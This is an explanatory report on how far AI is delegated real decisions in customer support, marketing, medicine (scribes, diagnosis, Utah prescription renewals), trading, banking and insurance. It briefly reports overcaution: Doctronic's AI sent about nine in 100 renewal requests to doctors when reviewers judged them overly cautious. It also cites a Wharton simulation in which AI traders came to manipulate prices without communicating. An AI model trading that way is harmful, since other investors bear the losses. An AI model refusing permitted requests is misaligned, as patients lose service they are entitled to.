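In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

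Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

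This is a small sum for an airline. If a chatbot saves $5 per conversation, one such payment (about US$600) uses up the savings from 120 conversations, so a company could still save money overall if it made one such payment per thousand conversations. But a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. If 10,000 passengers relied on the same wrong answer and each claimed C$650, the airline would owe C$6.5 million.

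Actions are riskier than answers, because a company can correct an answer but may never recover a refund paid to a fraudster. Companies can limit this risk by letting AI approve only small refunds. Suppose the AI wrongly approves 2% of these refunds, and a person who costs $3 per case would catch 90% of the mistakes. By the delegation rule, a human check is worthwhile only for refunds above about $170. The error rate might rise, though, because fraudsters look for requests that fool the system and repeat them.

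Identity checks are harder to make safe. If an AI system resets a password for the wrong person, that person may gain control of the whole account, and a limit on refunds doesn't prevent this. A company can therefore reasonably let AI explain how to reset a password but require a separate check before anyone resets one.

### Many drafts and quick tests in marketing

Marketing departments need many drafts and discard most of them, so a language model that can write twenty versions of an advertisement in a minute is useful to them. An advertiser can compare versions in an *A/B test*, which shows them to different randomly chosen groups and measures how often people click on each. A bad version wastes the money spent showing it to some of the audience, but the advertiser can withdraw it the same day.

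Having more drafts helps even if the average draft is no better. Suppose the share of viewers who click on an advertisement is normally distributed across drafts, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best of three drafts will then average 1.08%, and the best of twenty 1.19%. But this assumes the advertiser can tell which draft is best, and a standard test needs about 160,000 views of each version to distinguish reliably between click rates of 1% and 1.1%.

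A large retailer can get enough views in a day to test its advertisements precisely, but a local plumber can't. Most American firms are small, so many of those that use AI for marketing probably can't run such tests. They use AI because a draft costs almost nothing and a mediocre one does little damage. This is fairly good evidence that people adopt AI where errors do little harm, even if they can't measure the results well.

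Companies with enough data can also use clicks to train the model, by rewarding it for text that gets a higher click rate. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. In a ten-week randomised test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher with a model trained on past advertising results than with one trained only to imitate good examples. Both groups had an AI tool, so the test measures the value of feedback, not the advantage of AI over a human copywriter.

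In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 participants to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Participants who worked with AI produced more advertisements per person and wrote better text, but pairs of people produced better images. Ju and Aral then ran a selection of the advertisements online, where they received about five million views. Advertisements from both kinds of team performed about equally well overall. The main benefit of AI was therefore a larger number of advertisements, which is most useful to a company that can test them.

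Click rates are also an incomplete check on advertisements. A false claim about a price or a medicine may attract more clicks than the truth, so a company relying on A/B tests could choose an advertisement that gets it sued. Someone still has to check the facts, as with a chatbot's answers about refunds.

### Checking averages instead of answers

Support and marketing departments can't cheaply check the quality of every output, but they can compare averages over thousands of chats or advertisements. These comparisons reveal a problem only after customers have encountered it, so they are a sensible check only where each mistake does little harm. Low potential harm therefore encourages adoption both by making people less worried about mistakes and by letting companies learn from them.

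Shop owners use AI to write advertisements without testing them, and support workers accept suggested greetings, because mistakes in these tasks do little harm. This is a weaker explanation for why support departments let AI answer customers on its own. Long before they had language models, these departments had recorded their work, measured its results and arranged for somebody to take over difficult cases. Without that preparation, they would probably have used AI to draft replies just as early, but would have taken longer to let it answer customers on its own.

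## Medical notes and medical decisions

A doctor in an American hospital may let AI draft the note about a patient but still make the diagnosis without it. Both tasks involve the same staff, patients and regulators, so comparing them leaves fewer other differences to account for than comparing hospitals with law firms or shops. Health care as a whole uses AI at about the average rate across sectors, but some of its tasks have adopted AI much faster than others.

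### From recording to signed note

*Ambient documentation*, also known as an AI scribe, is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. The doctor first asks the patient for consent to record. A phone or microphone records the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a language model summarises it under the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan. In the tools that UCLA tested, the draft goes straight into the patient's record, according to the trial registration reproduced in BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and is then responsible for its contents.

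With older dictation software, the doctor chose every word. But an AI scribe has to interpret a conversation, so it can omit a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out. If a patient mentions that her sister takes blood thinners, the draft note might say the patient takes them.

Some of these errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe working in Dutch that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care. In another draft, the heart drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient was having no fun. A more worrying draft advised continuing chemotherapy, because the patient had talked about cancer treatment during a visit to a heart clinic. That sentence looks sensible, so a tired doctor could easily miss the error.

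### How far scribes have spread

By 2025, 62% of the 2,784 American hospitals that keep their records in Epic's software had adopted an ambient AI tool, according to the Rollins School of Public Health. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Graetz et al., 2026), the study behind this figure, found more adoption among hospitals that were larger, not-for-profit, busier or financially stronger. IntuitionLabs cites a study in which 31.5% of hospitals used any generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. Hospitals seem to have carried out these plans, though those that use Epic are not typical of all hospitals.

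The American Medical Association's 2026 survey puts AI adoption among doctors at 81%, as Garewal (2026) reports in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*. The figure was 38% in 2023. It counts doctors who use any kind of AI, so it doesn't show how many use an AI scribe.

Doctors who have an AI scribe often leave it switched off. In the UCLA trial, doctors used theirs in about three in ten visits. In a larger study of five institutions, only 32% of users used it in more than half of their visits. A hospital can therefore count as an adopter while its doctors still write most notes themselves.

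### What the trials found

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working for two months. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar, Baumann and their team (2026) gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin a scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, chosen at random, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. The five-institution study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, compared about 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues but did not assign the scribes at random.

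| Study | Time spent on notes | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 9.5% less | 0.23 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4, possibly by chance |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX Copilot | No clear change | 0.32 points lower on the same scale |
| Afshar and Baumann | 21 minutes a day less | 20% lower |
| Mass General Brigham | 16 minutes a day less (10%) | Not studied |

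The savings are small partly because doctors used the scribes for a minority of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, the notes for those visits took about a third less time. Reading and correcting the draft would then take much of the remaining time.

Vendors report bigger savings. Athenahealth, a medical records company, says its own tool saves each clinician more than two workdays a month (Pennic, 2026, *How athenaOne’s Native Ambient AI Saves Two Workdays Monthly Per Clinician*). By comparison, saving sixteen minutes a day adds up to just over five hours over 20 working days.

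The effect on burnout seems larger than the time savings would explain. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But the study had no comparison group, and even in the randomised trials the doctors knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own exhaustion. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 13 such studies, the range of effects to expect in a new setting includes no improvement in burnout. Still, doctors may value looking at the patient instead of a keyboard, even if they go home at the same time.

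It is still unclear how often the notes are wrong. The UCLA doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and they reported one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, average scores for different aspects of note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, according to Consultant360. An opinion column in American Bazaar (2026) cites studies with hallucination rates from about 1% to 31%, depending on the method and the definition. The range may be this wide partly because some studies count false statements and others count notes that contain at least one. If 1% of statements are false and errors are independent, about 26% of notes with 30 statements will contain at least one false statement.

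### Why notes moved quickly

Doctors can easily check an AI-drafted note because they have just seen the patient. They know whether they discussed chemotherapy, for example, and can correct the draft before anyone relies on it. Omissions are harder to catch, since a doctor reading a fluent draft may not notice that an allergy is missing. Checking a diagnosis may take more tests, or months of waiting to see how the illness develops.

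AI scribes generally fall outside the approval process for medical devices because they record visits and don't recommend treatment. A hospital can buy one as it buys other office software, and the maker can improve the model without the regulator's approval. Their regulatory status would be less clear if they began suggesting diagnoses.

Doctors also wanted relief from paperwork, so hospital managers didn't have to persuade them that the problem existed. After its trial, the Wisconsin health system increased its licences from 66 to more than 600, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026).

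The companies that supply medical records software have since made adoption even easier. Epic is making its own AI charting broadly available to its customers, and PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale* argues that building it into the record removes the integration work that slowed earlier products. This may hurt the startups that proved the market existed, because Epic controls the system their notes must go into. Abridge, one of the leading scribe makers, has expanded into checking hospital bills.

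### Billing and consent

Scribes can also increase a health system's income. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that scribes and AI billing tools are raising the cost of health care, as reported in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). One health system took in $1,004 more per provider each month.

Extra patients probably account for little of that. In the five-institution study, scribe users saw half a patient more per week and brought in $167 more per month, or about $77 per extra visit. At that rate, $1,004 would require 13 extra visits a month. More likely, doctors charged more for the same visits. American doctors bill each visit at one of several levels of complexity, and Medicare pays roughly $40 more for a moderately complex follow-up visit than for a simple one. Moving 25 visits a month up one level would bring in about $1,000.

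Higher billing may be honest, because the scribe may record work that doctors did but were too busy to write down. But the scribe may also record a problem that the patient mentioned in passing and the doctor never treated, and an insurer that sees only the note can't easily tell the difference. Before a bill goes out, Abridge's new product compares the hospital's claims with what people said at the bedside, according to Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI*. This check could remove unsupported charges or find missed ones, and a hospital has a stronger financial interest in finding missed ones.

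Recording patients raises objections too. Lewis (2026) argues in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* that health care needs rules to protect patients' privacy and their control over recordings before scribes become compulsory. UCLA required doctors to get patients' verbal consent and kept track of refusals. But a patient who depends on the doctor may find it awkward to refuse, and may not know how long the company keeps the recording.

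### Many authorised devices, less use

AI for diagnosis is much older than AI scribes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most makers only had to show that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so authorisation is weak evidence that patients do better or that hospitals use the device.

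Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford looked for AI devices in about 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. Only analysis of the heart's arteries (about 67,000 claims) and screening for diabetic eye disease (about 15,000) had more than 10,000 claims. These figures understate total use because hospitals usually can't bill separately for software that helps radiologists, so its use doesn't appear in the claims.

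Much of this software changes the order in which radiologists work. A program that suspects bleeding in the brain can move a scan to the top of the list and alert the stroke team. The patient may get treatment sooner, but a radiologist still has to read every scan. Other programs measure tumours or mark suspicious spots, and these can create work if the radiologist has to dismiss many false alarms. The review of cognitive workload rates the certainty of the evidence on imaging AI as very low, and cites one study in which detection software increased the workload.

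AI has replaced some readings in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used software to send low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The number of readings fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers. Results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The same software would save less work in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

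### Language models in diagnosis

Language models can reason about a whole case, which image software can't. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested this in two randomised trials with written cases. In the first, published in 2024, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosis, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The doctors probably gained so little from it because many used it like a search engine or stuck to their first opinion.

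In the second trial, in 2025, 92 doctors described how they would manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. This time they did about as well as the model alone. The difference between the two trials suggests that the benefit depends on the task and how doctors use the model, as well as on the model's ability.

Written cases leave out the work of learning what is wrong from a patient who may be confused or in pain. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 real visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. A language model from OpenAI monitored the record in the background and warned clinicians when it detected a possible mistake. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without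 it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the two groups. OpenAI took part in the study.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better by themselves. A lack of capability is therefore an even less convincing reason for hospitals to keep relying on humans for diagnosis. But the trials mostly tested advice to clinicians, and a hospital that wanted to delegate diagnosis would need to know how a model performs when nobody corrects it.

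### Rules and payment

American law makes it much easier to sell software that advises clinicians than software that makes medical decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, must not analyse scans or other medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation to let software give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

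The maker may therefore be exempt from the approval process if a doctor can review the software's reasons, but usually isn't if the doctor has to take the answer on trust. This makes it hard to say whether advisory software spreads because the law is lenient or because doctors can check it.

The way hospitals are paid also favours some uses of AI over others. Medicare usually pays for a visit or a scan, whatever software the hospital uses. A hospital that buys a program to find lung nodules must therefore recover the cost by treating more patients or saving staff time. An AI scribe can pay for itself within weeks through higher bills. A more accurate diagnosis may save money years later, when the patient has a different insurer.

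Differences in liability for human and AI errors also discourage hospitals from delegating diagnosis to AI. A doctor who signs an inaccurate AI-written note is liable too, but can reduce that risk by reading the note before signing it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing prescription renewals that don't require a human decision. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system from Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by a physician, describes how it works. The patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then renews prescriptions without this review and refers a request to a clinician only when its own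 rules require it.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's system can't renew controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a treatment. Even with these limits, state and federal laws technically don't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

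Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals, or about nine of every 100 requests, overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since begun an independent review.

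Use has been modest. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 260 a month in a state of 3.5 million people. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. That is well below the 72% it recommended for renewal, so the two figures must measure different things. Patients may have abandoned some requests or asked for medicines that the system couldn't renew. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after two doctors had disagreed with the AI.

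The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect, and called for the programme to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. The two have since set up a joint working group.

The board's chairman, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients he sees after six months have often developed new problems. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, also require blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system has access to the results. If it doesn't, it can't refer a patient because of them. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to require access to patients' records, and compared the pilot with the information that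 human prescribers routinely have. This is the right comparison, since a hurried doctor may also renew a prescription without looking at the latest test, although the doctor can usually look it up.

It is also harder to know whom to blame when an AI wrongly renews a prescription. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. The patient may therefore bear more of the loss than after a doctor's mistake, which makes delegating renewals to AI cheaper for the company.

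Utah has kept expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Legion's pilot covers prescription renewals in mental health care, where the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access. In October, the state allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have schemes for temporarily relaxing rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

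### Chatbots outside the hospital's control

Doctors and patients can start using AI before a hospital or state acts. In a survey by the scribe maker Heidi Health, 83% of clinicians had adopted AI before their employer had an official policy (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption*). The company benefits from this result, and its respondents may be unusually keen on AI. But a doctor can easily type a question into a phone between patients. OpenEvidence, a free chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, said in 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used it daily. Even if the true share were half the company's figure, AI advice on medical decisions would have spread about as quickly as scribes did.

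This informal use is augmentation, and hospitals may know little about it. A doctor who consults a chatbot and then orders a test leaves the same record as one who orders the test without consulting a chatbot. If the doctor pastes in details that identify the patient, the hospital may also have a privacy problem it can't detect.

Patients sometimes act on an AI's answer without asking a professional. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what to do. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or didn't recognise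 the right suggestion among several. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but in this trial the models' scores when tested alone were a poor guide to how well people did with them.

### Separating approval, checking and payment

AI for medical notes and AI for diagnosis differ in approval, checking and payment, so comparing them can't show which of the three matters most. The comparison does make general explanations less likely, such as that doctors dislike technology or that hospitals can't buy software. Other medical uses combine these factors differently.

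| Use | Device approval | Does a clinician check each output? | Payment | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient notes | Usually not needed | Yes | Often raises bills | Wide |
| Chatbots for doctors | Often not needed | Yes | None | Wide |
| Sorting urgent scans | Needed | Yes | Rarely separate | Fairly wide in stroke care |
| Autonomous eye screening | Needed and granted | No | Separate fee | Small |
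| Renewals in Utah | State rules waived | At first | $4 from the patient | Small |

Extra payment doesn't seem necessary for fast adoption, because doctors use chatbots that bring in no money. The early use of AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente also suggests this. Its doctors used them in more than 300,000 visits within ten weeks, although Kaiser receives most of its income as fixed premiums and gains little from billing a visit at a higher level. But its payments for older patients depend on recorded diagnoses, so better notes may still have brought in money.

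Medical AI tools that need regulatory approval can still be widely used. Viz.ai, whose FDA-authorised software alerts stroke teams to urgent scans, says that more than 1,500 hospitals use its products. Doctors still read the scans, so hospitals that use the software haven't delegated the diagnosis to it.

Eye screening is the most informative case. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that photographs the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Medicare pays for the test, and the maker accepts liability for the software's errors. Although approval, payment and liability were largely settled, the claims data show little use. A scribe needs only a phone, but eye screening requires a special camera, someone to operate it and enough diabetic patients. If the equipment costs $15,000 and each test brings in $45, a clinic needs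 more than 330 tests to recover the cost, before paying the operator. This supports the view that complementary investment matters, and suggests that removing legal barriers to other autonomous tools would sometimes achieve little.

Utah could show whether the doctor's check, rather than some other factor, limits how much the AI is used. A doctor reviews the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal, and later requests after renewal. The groups will switch at different times, while the price and the legal waiver stay the same. If the AI completes many more requests in the groups that have switched than in those that haven't, the doctor's check was the bottleneck. If the numbers barely change, the limit is more likely to be missing records, the short list of medicines or patients' lack of interest.

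## Trading, banking and insurance

Finance is heavily regulated, yet it is one of the sectors that use AI most. Financial firms have used computers to make important decisions for decades. Trading programs buy and sell shares without human approval, banks score loan applicants, and insurers set premiums with statistical models. Firms mostly use language models for other work, such as programming and reading documents.

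British supervisors publish the most detailed figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received answers from 196 firms, and 86% of them used AI. Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
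|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. At most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. That figure is probably higher among trading firms, because the survey also covers insurers and other firms that trade little.

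The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 55% of individual AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 16% of uses as high in materiality, meaning importance to their business or finances, and 62% as low. Highly material uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. Insurers were also the most likely to use AI at all (95%), and adoption differs more between kinds of decision than between types of firm.

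In the 2024 survey, 75% of firms used AI, which the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes as significantly higher than the average across the economy. The supervisors warn against comparing this figure directly with the 86% for 2026, because the two surveys differed in respondents and scope.

### Programs that already trade

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited estimates that high-frequency trading made up at least half of American share trading. High-frequency traders use programs that hold shares for seconds or minutes and earn a tiny profit on each trade. Many of these firms trade with their own money, so they pay for their programs' mistakes.

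Trading firms can also learn from their profits and losses whether a program works, and for some strategies they learn this quickly. Traders measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio S, which is its average yearly profit (above what a safe investment would earn) divided by the standard deviation of that profit. If results are independent over time, it takes about (2/S)² years to be reasonably sure that a strategy's profits aren't just luck. This is about ten trading days for a high-frequency strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 10, but four years for an investor who holds shares for months and might have a Sharpe ratio of 1. Firms have automated the strategies with fast feedback most completely.

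A faulty program can still ruin a firm within an hour. In August 2012, an error in new software at the broker Knight Capital set off more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. American brokers must use *pre-trade limits*, which block an order before it reaches the exchange if it is too large, far from the current price or beyond the trader's credit. The SEC fined Knight because its controls were inadequate. These limits can block an order without anyone understanding why the program placed it. They reduce the loss from an uncaught error, which makes it safer to delegate trading to software.

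### What language models add to trading

Trading programs traded on news before language models existed. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost about $136 billion, partly because programs reacted to the message. Language models can extract far more information from a text than those programs could. They can compare a company's annual report with last year's, summarise a call with investors or write the code to test a trading idea. In 2023, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT's ratings of news headlines predicted the next day's share returns.

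Traders usually check a strategy by testing it on past prices, but this works badly with language models. A model trained on text about the 2020 pandemic can seem to predict which shares fell that spring when it is reproducing information from its training data. A fair test can use only data from after the model's training, and little of that exists for a new model.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This must refer to newer AI, since these firms have long used automated trading. They may doubt that they can test an AI agent properly, or may not expect it to trade better than their existing programs. A lack of controls can't be the whole reason, because pre-trade limits would apply to an agent's orders too.

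A firm's own limits also can't catch every risk. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI traders that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices as they reacted to each other. A limit that checks one order at a time wouldn't detect this, and other investors would bear much of the loss.

### Banks and the rules on models

Banks use AI widely where mistakes are easy to undo. A fraud detection program scores a card payment while the customer waits and blocks it if it looks suspicious. If the program is wrong, the customer can often confirm the payment within a minute. A third of the firms in the 2024 British survey used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to start within three years. In 2026, the most common agents were for coding and office work, while only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers.

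Mistakes in lending take much longer to appear. Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 people and its model predicts that 4% will default. If 6% do, the bank may need two years to find out, and by then it has 200 more bad loans than it expected. It also never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

American bank supervisors have published guidance on such models since 2011, and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of checking a model:

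- Experts examine its design, assumptions and data.
- The bank compares its outputs with what actually happened.
- The bank keeps monitoring it in case customers or markets change.

People independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made should critically review models. Under the guidance, checks should be most thorough where a model affects large sums or serves an important purpose, so a model that approves mortgages needs more thorough checks than one that forecasts help desk calls.

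These checks work better for a model that predicts a default rate than for one that summarises a loan application, because a summary has no later outcome to compare it with. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these tools. Banks therefore have detailed advice for older kinds of credit model but little for language models. Supervisors don't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the advice, though they may still do so for unsafe practices.

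The evidence on whether current rules slow banks' adoption of AI is mixed. British firms told supervisors that the rules do not block safe adoption, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), on the Bank of England's meetings with firms, reports that cautious risk departments and traditional ways of checking models do slow deployment. Both can be true if the rules let a bank decide how to check its models, and its risk department chooses a method designed for older ones.

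Banks also depend on AI that they didn't build. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that British firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders that refuse someone credit must tell them why. The CFPB, the country's consumer finance regulator, says in its commentary on the rule that the lender must disclose the principal reasons. Under the rule itself, saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough.

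A lender that uses a traditional scorecard can easily explain why it rejected an applicant. Suppose approved applicants average 620 points, the minimum is 600 and an applicant has 560. Compared with the average, the applicant lost 50 points for missed payments and 20 for a short credit history, and gained 10 for income. In the rejection letter, the lender gives the missed payments and the short history as the reasons.

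Lenders can estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, even with more complex models that don't just add up points. One common method, *Shapley values*, averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. In the 2024 survey, 64% of British firms using AI used this method. A language model can write a fluent reason for refusing a loan, but that reason may not be what led to its answer. The duty to explain decisions therefore doesn't stop lenders from automating them, but it favours models that let lenders estimate each input's effect.

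American rules have recently loosened. In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders that they couldn't excuse themselves by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault). It withdrew this warning in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, although the duty to give reasons remains. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that supervisors also dropped their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. In July 2026 the credit rule stopped covering lending practices that disadvantage a protected group only through their effects, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. If regulation was the main obstacle, American banks should now adopt newer AI for credit decisions faster than banks in countries that haven't loosened their rules, but it is too early to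 tell whether they will.

### Old core systems

Many banks keep their accounts on mainframes that run programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Some banks update their records in overnight batches, so an agent that reads the records at noon may miss a payment made that morning. Connecting an agent to such a system is expensive, and a mistake in the connection could affect every account.

Newer firms, which have fewer old systems, seem to be ahead. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond pilots. The law firm thinks most of this 21% are financial technology companies. As with coding agents, banks are more likely to be behind because of their old systems than because of regulation, but financial technology companies also choose simpler products,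 which are easier to automate.

### Insurance claims and prices

Insurers handle huge numbers of documents, such as repair estimates, medical records and photographs of damage. AI can extract the relevant facts and send simple claims for quick payment. In an earlier survey of 194 American home insurers, 54% used AI for claims and 35% for setting prices, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*, named after the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association.

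In the association's newer survey of 93 health insurers, 92% were using AI, planning to use it or considering it (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). This count is generous because the survey also included ordinary statistical models. Even so, no insurer was using an AI model to calculate the factors that determine its prices, although several were researching it. A pricing mistake affects every customer who buys the policy, and the insurer learns its cost only as claims arrive over the following year or more. In many states, insurers must also file their prices with the regulator.

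American health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. In the same survey, 52 of the 76 insurers that sold individual plans used, planned or were exploring AI to approve authorisation requests, but only 9 to deny them. Approvals and denials involve the same records, staff and software, so neither capability nor old computer systems can easily explain the difference.

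An insurer that considered only its own costs might prefer to automate denials. If it wrongly refused 100 treatments that cost $10,000 each, and ten patients appealed and won, it would still keep $900,000, while the patients would bear the harm. Insurers' reluctance to automate denials therefore suggests that lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity restrain them. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical need. But California was not among the 16 states that ran the survey, so its law can't be the whole explanation. Insurers also approve most requests, so automating approvals saves more work than automating denials.

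The count of nine probably misses some of AI's influence. If AI approves 800 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 200 to a person, it hasn't denied any, but the reviewer may guess that those 200 are doubtful. Insurers plan to use far more automatic approval, and told state regulators that they hope to approve 80% of complete requests within minutes in 2027, up from about 20%, according to Word &amp; Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*.

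### Lawsuits over denials

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off payment for older people's care. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff but doesn't decide coverage. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the case has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information. No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true.

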